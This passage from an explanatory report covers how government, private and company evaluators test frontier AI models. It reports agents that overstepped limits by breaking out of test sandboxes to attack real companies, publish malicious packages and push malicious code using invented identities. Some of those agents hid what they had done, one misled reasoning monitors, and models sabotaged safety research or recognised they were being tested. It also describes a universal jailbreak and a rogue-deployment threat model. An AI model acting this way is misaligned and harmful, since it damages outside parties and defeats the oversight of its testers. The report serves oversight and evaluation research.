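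Wijk and colleagues had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI could redact their report. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The period they examined began on 26 June, so it left out the first messages in May.

METR has since called on companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results.

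### Four incidents involving Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. All three took place in test environments run by Irregular, a private evaluation company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open.

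Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

| Model | What it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and kept attacking, in all four runs |
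| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, including one at a security company | Saw signs that the internet was real but decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after it scanned about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. The model then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into its systems.

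By 30 July, Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It reports finding no other cases as serious.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI compared two simulated networks by running agents based on seven models on them, 122 times in total. It isolated the agents from its own systems but deliberately gave them internet access.

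UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

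In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the test as it ran.

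### What the testers changed

UK AISI halted all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. In August it announced tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work, and on 23 October an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

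Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed the internal ones first, then allowed outside partners to restart under new rules, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and partners check this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, so that partners can find weaknesses.
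- Partners confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet.
- A live monitor ends any run that goes out of scope and alerts a person.

The fourth rule addresses the mistake in the Irregular tests. A false claim about the environment gives a model a reason to dismiss real websites as fake, while an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

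OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the package store from the test environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions across its training and testing. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

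Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran new monitors of this type on its main incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

Faster alerts help only if people act on them, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue in June. Researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

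### Dangerous models or faulty tests?

There is plenty of evidence that the tests were badly set up. Irregular's environment was open to the internet, although Claude was told in its prompt that it was not. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going out of scope. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that the institute had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online.

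Impossible tasks were also a problem at OpenAI. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The missing safeguards mattered too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its public products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

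These faults explain how the agents reached outsiders better than why they kept going. Some of UK AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI's agents broke through working barriers, and OpenAI found that the research model had learned some of this behaviour in training by earning rewards for getting around restrictions.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later decided it had given those statements too much weight. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence available to it. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the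 evidence was unambiguous.

The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first appeared. In most of the reruns, it continued the attack.

In UK AISI's test, too, a Mythos 5 agent came close to the right conclusion. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". Even so, it apparently went on treating the developers as part of the exercise.

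Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The general danger was less surprising. UK AISI had published a test of sandbox escapes in March, and on 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI had seen its own agents misbehave for weeks. Most of these incidents required both a faulty set-up and the model's behaviour, so fixing only the set-ups would let the behaviour reappear wherever another barrier fails.

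In September, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra had caused fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of simulated workplaces, so a model's good behaviour in workplace tests does not guarantee that it will behave well in hacking tests.

### What isolation costs

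An agent in a sealed sandbox cannot look up a technique or download a tool that a real attacker would use, so the test may underestimate the model. Testers can put useful software in the sandbox beforehand, but they have to guess what the agent will need. OpenAI's package store was meant to solve this problem, but it became the main route out of the sandbox.

The other protections also affect the results. If a monitor ends a run early, testers do not learn whether the agent would have solved the task. Instructions to stay within scope make the test safer, but a criminal using the model would not give them.

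Isolation also makes it harder to study the behaviour behind these incidents. In Anthropic's replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real internet. It still allows tests with internet access, but first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

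## What do government institutes test?

UK AISI regularly measures how well new models can hack, and it was doing this work when its agents attacked outsiders in July 2026. It also tests whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, how hard their safeguards are to break, and whether they act against their users' intentions. The US institute concentrates on national security and has far less money. Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model, so both depend on developers' cooperation.

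### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory right to inspect models. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaborations. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026. In its first year, the institute focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. It now also tests some open models.

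AISI had a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now reports more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

UK AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests. A private biosecurity firm, for example, is unlikely to know what the intelligence services know about a particular weapons programme. AISI can also call on other parts of government. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's authority on computer security, helped review the design of AISI's newest hacking test.

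Working for the state also has drawbacks. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff, and slow security clearance that can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions. If the institute cannot clear the best specialist for a test, it benefits less from its access to secrets.

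### The US institute and its new name

The American body has had three names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Most of the centre's known work came out under the name CAISI.

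The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on the centre. Without a statute, an administration can rename or redirect the centre fairly easily.

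In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These added to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five major developers (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government evaluators can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that works on AI and national security.

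Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Several of these evaluations may concern the same model. The total also includes work that needed no agreement with the developer. The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists, is presumably an example, because anyone can download that model.

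### ChatGPT Agent

AISI lists finding and helping to fix critical vulnerabilities among its main achievements of 2025. One of the best-known cases that year was ChatGPT Agent, which both institutes attacked.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, which had received early access, had found two previously unknown security flaws in the product. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

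UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The CAISI case is good evidence for attacking whole systems, as Sinha and colleagues recommend. A team that tested only the model would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security team might have given up at the protections that the hijacked agent got past.

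### GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

In April 2026, UK AISI evaluated GPT-5.5's hacking ability and OpenAI's attempts to keep criminals from using the model. GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% pass rate on the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

For the safeguard test, OpenAI supplied a set of malicious requests that the system should refuse. UK AISI's red teamers found a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with all of them, including when it worked as an agent over several turns. Finding it reportedly took six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

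Experts could therefore break an earlier version in less than a working day, but it is unknown whether they could have broken the final one. A fix that nobody outside the company has tested deserves less confidence than one that has survived a second attack, which was apparently planned in this case.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time UK AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These times depend on the testers' skill and the methods they had. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert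 hours may become a less useful measure of protection.

### GPT-6 Astra and simulated supply-chain attacks

In September 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of its assignment. The test ran in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. The institute was looking for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

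GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Another figure given for the evaluation is 60 out of 499, or 12.0%, which cannot describe the same set of runs as the 29.2%. The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each, for example, while the larger total may combine several versions of the test, including some in which attacks were rarer. The 29.2% is the right figure for comparing Astra with Sol because it comes with matching results for the other models, but it is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack under different instructions.

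UK AISI also tried clearer instructions, which restricted the agent to a list of local systems. Under these, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. These remaining attacks are harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so a developer who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have ranked Astra the safest of the three.

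UK AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It also found past incidents useful for deciding what to test, but acknowledged that they do not help to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

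When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed the model was better aligned than Sol. On 9 September, less than three weeks before UK AISI published its result, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of Claude Opus 5 and let the institute choose its own tests of hacking and alignment. The system card reproduces the institute's findings word for word, which guards against a flattering summary by Anthropic.

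The hacking tests used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the agent must complete a chain of attacks to reach a goal. The table adds results for other models, and a dash means no published result is known.

| Range | What it simulates | Claude Opus 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network with weak security | Solved in 8 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 solved it in 2 of 10 |
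| Doing Life | Similar network with basic defences | Reached step 22 of 23 | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 3 of 5 flags at best | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route | — | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 |

UK AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack a small, weakly protected company network if it already had a way in, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. The test ranges had no active defenders, and nobody acted on the alarms the agent set off, so a high score does not show that a model could get past a competent security team. A larger computing budget would probably have improved the results, though.

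For the alignment tests, the institute gave Opus 5 a simulated job as a research agent at an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. In one version the model started from scratch, and in another it picked up from a transcript in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue.

Opus 5 did not sabotage any research when it started from scratch. The table gives the other main results. The last column shows how often a model could tell real user data from a synthetic copy when shown both. Guessing would score 50%.

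| Model | Partly refused to help with safety research | Continued sabotage | Reasoning did not match output | Told real data from synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |

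Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July incident, continued it far more often than any other model.

The last column makes the good results harder to trust. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the runs it began from scratch and 2.8% of those it took over. But when asked directly, it could usually tell real data from fake, so these low rates do not prove that it failed to recognise the tests. UK AISI wrote that it could not be confident the model would behave as well in real use. The tests covered only research sabotage, and the institute had worked with Anthropic on methods for making the scenarios realistic.

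### A harder range

UK AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released that year would solve it. The agent had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, so the agent had to find its own way in.

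GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

An error in the set-up made the task easier than UK AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's explanation that the models began with more access to internal systems than planned, though without login credentials. The network also lacked a security team, and one of Windows' standard protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether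 they could break in from outside, which the next version will test separately.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC published advice to organisations alongside the result, an official warning that a private evaluator would find hard to arrange.

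### Testing across countries

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs joint exercises among institutes. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, led one on languages in 2025. Participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both the models' safeguards and the automated judges that graded the answers were more reliable in some languages than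 in others. A developer that tests in English and relies on a model to grade translated answers could miss both problems.

The network turned to testing agents in an exercise that AISI reported in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, so it does not rank the models. Agents are difficult to compare across countries because an agent that leaks nothing may have refused to or may have got stuck, and a tester has to read the transcript to find out which. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on common practices.

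### Objections and replies

Voluntary access leaves developers with a good deal of control. A company can decline a test or provide an early checkpoint instead of the finished model, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 5 itself. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends working directly with developers as a way to find and fix flaws before systems are widely used. The ChatGPT Agent case supports his view, since OpenAI responded within a day, but in the GPT-5.5 case the institute could not confirm that the repair had worked. Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased closed model.

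UK AISI has published selectively from the start. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. This is a sound reason to withhold test questions and working jailbreaks, since a developer could train on the questions and a criminal could use the jailbreaks, but it does not justify withholding headline results. The institute has since published many headline results, along with a report on an incident in its own testing.

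The American centre, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried in La Nación. Outsiders can learn little from the count of more than 40 evaluations because they cannot read the findings.

Critics also object that a focus on national security leaves out everyday harms. The criticism fits the American agreements, but UK AISI has studied a wider range of topics, including chatbots' flattery of users, the information they give voters, and whether they identify themselves as AI when asked. It also ran a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Its public tests of new models before release, though, have mostly concerned hacking, safeguards and misalignment, and developers' bias tests seldom get the same outside scrutiny.

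The concern about political direction is most serious in the United States. CAISI's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the government to soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

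In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official justified the plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. That is possible, but more money would not make up for findings the centre could not publish. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

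UK AISI is also part of a government department, so a future minister could put similar pressure on it. For now, it has a stronger public record of independence from developers, because it has published unwelcome results about OpenAI's models while relying on OpenAI for access to them.

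## What do private and non-profit evaluators test?

Developers also use a small group of private and non-profit evaluators, most of which specialise in one kind of risk. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded who had tested each company's leading model. OpenAI named nine outside organisations for GPT-5, including the two government institutes and Microsoft's red team. Anthropic named two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI had used outside testers but did not name them, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testers for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

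The table brings the main names on that list up to date.

| Evaluator | Speciality | How it tests | Latest known work with a developer | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, including AI that speeds up AI research | Long tasks with known human completion times, and reviews of companies' internal evidence | Anthropic, November 2026 | Time horizons and public reviews |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Simulated situations in which a model might deceive or scheme | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Findings in system cards, some separate reports |
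| SecureBio | Biology | Virology questions, agent tasks and manual red teaming | Anthropic, October 2026 | Test scores and reviews |
| Irregular | Hacking | Attacks on real and simulated systems | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), 2026 | Success rates and case studies |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Public contests and automated attackers | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), 2026 | Sets of attacks and success rates |
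| FAR.AI | Attacks on safeguards | Jailbreak stress tests | OpenAI (GPT-5), 2025 | Research papers and benchmarks |

Irregular is on the 2025 list under its former name, Pattern Labs. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The biggest change since then has been at Anthropic, where six METR employees now work inside the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic is also arranging work with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and was in talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into three months earlier.

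The specialities overlap. For GPT-5, Gray Swan also collected jailbreaks related to biological weapons, and METR looked at strategic sabotage, which is close to Apollo's field.

Evaluators can also test a model without its developer's help, but only once it is public. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page reports a February 2026 test of whether models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without a jailbreak.

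### A direct test: Irregular and GPT-6 Astra

Irregular worked with OpenAI to measure how well GPT-6 Astra could hack. Irregular's main test set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. In each one, the model gets an objective that Irregular can verify, such as running code on a database server, but nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. Some challenges therefore require a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the product's makers don't know about.

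Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives results for CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with many stages, and Atomic Challenges, a set of narrower tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
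| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions were evidently a bit off, so the score of zero on the elite challenges is easier to interpret than the gap between medium and hard. Irregular doesn't state how many attempts the models got at each challenge, so its percentages are hard to compare with other evaluators'.

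The ability to evade detection barely improved. UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for an intruder, so a model could become much better at attacking them without becoming any better at staying hidden.

Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One let Astra run code on a widely used open-source database system, including its latest release at the time. Another let an app on an up-to-date mobile device alter or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular is reporting the vulnerabilities to the companies and groups responsible for the products.

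Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Astra's later success on UK AISI's hardened network does not necessarily contradict this, because that test turned out easier than the institute had intended. "Hardened" probably meant something less demanding there than in Irregular's elite challenges.

### Tests by a competitor

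In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for false statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

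A competing AI company has advantages that few other evaluators can match. Its staff have trained similar models and know where they tend to fail, and the company already has a large collection of tests and the computing power to run them. It also has no reason to be lenient with the other company's model.

Competitors have a reason to judge a rival's model harshly, so a bad result from one needs confirmation from someone else. The comparison may be unfair even if everyone acts in good faith, because a company has usually spent months fixing the faults its own tests reveal in its own models. Two companies that train models in similar ways may also miss the same faults. A developer is unlikely to show its closest competitor an unreleased model or explain how it trained one, which rules out much of the work METR does.

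### A review of methods: gpt-oss

Anyone can download and retrain the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so filters and account bans can't protect them. OpenAI confirmed that the ordinary version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. It also fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to test whether a malicious user could train it past those thresholds.

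The researchers also gave the retrained models tools such as web browsing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that these models scored below o3, a closed model that was itself below the "High" level. On biological tests, they scored about the same as the best existing open models or slightly higher. OpenAI used this comparison to argue that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what a malicious user could already do.

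That argument depends on the quality of the retraining. If OpenAI's researchers had done it badly, a low score would have been falsely reassuring, because a skilled attacker could later have done better. The quality of the retraining was therefore the main thing for outsiders to check. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments and made 17 recommendations to the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to some of the outside assessors' suggestions and explained why it rejected others.

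The scope was intentionally narrow, and OpenAI provided the guidelines on which recommendations would count. METR could recommend improvements to an experiment but had less room to question whether OpenAI should have run a different one. Still, recommendations made before release come early enough to change the experiment, unlike criticism of the finished paper.

### A review of the whole risk argument

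METR has also reviewed Anthropic's overall case that a model is safe enough. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned *sabotage*, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model inserting hidden weaknesses into code, poisoning the training data of future models, or escaping the company's control, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

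METR received an unredacted draft on 11 February 2026 and asked about more than two dozen points. It then graded each main claim on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion but has two main objections to the argument. One is to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its view as "uncertain", partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it did not check the two models in exactly the same way.

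The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's system card, three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR was concerned that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

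METR found the problem with the survey by comparing two documents and asking how Anthropic had reached its answer. Attacking Opus 4.6 would not have exposed the problem.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The review therefore improved the report's argument as well as assessing it. But METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a new model.

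METR first tried this kind of review in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has since done several more. Its original review of a chapter in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was less favourable. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

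Later reviews differed a lot in depth, even for chapters of the same document. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the company's August risk report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive private data. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

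### Several companies at once

A review of one model at release doesn't cover the models that a company uses internally and may never release. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from these internal models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI.

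METR assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Agents in OpenAI's hacking tests began leaving each other messages in the same month that METR published the report.

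The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of any of their private information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, and wouldn't have known if one of the four had withdrawn because the findings were embarrassing. METR also acknowledges that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. These were probably reasonable concessions for a pilot that depended on goodwill, but they make the report a poor guide to which company is the most careful.

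METR lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026. The assessment it published in November, after an 11-week investigation, covers only Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

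METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers then have to trust METR on much of its assessment.

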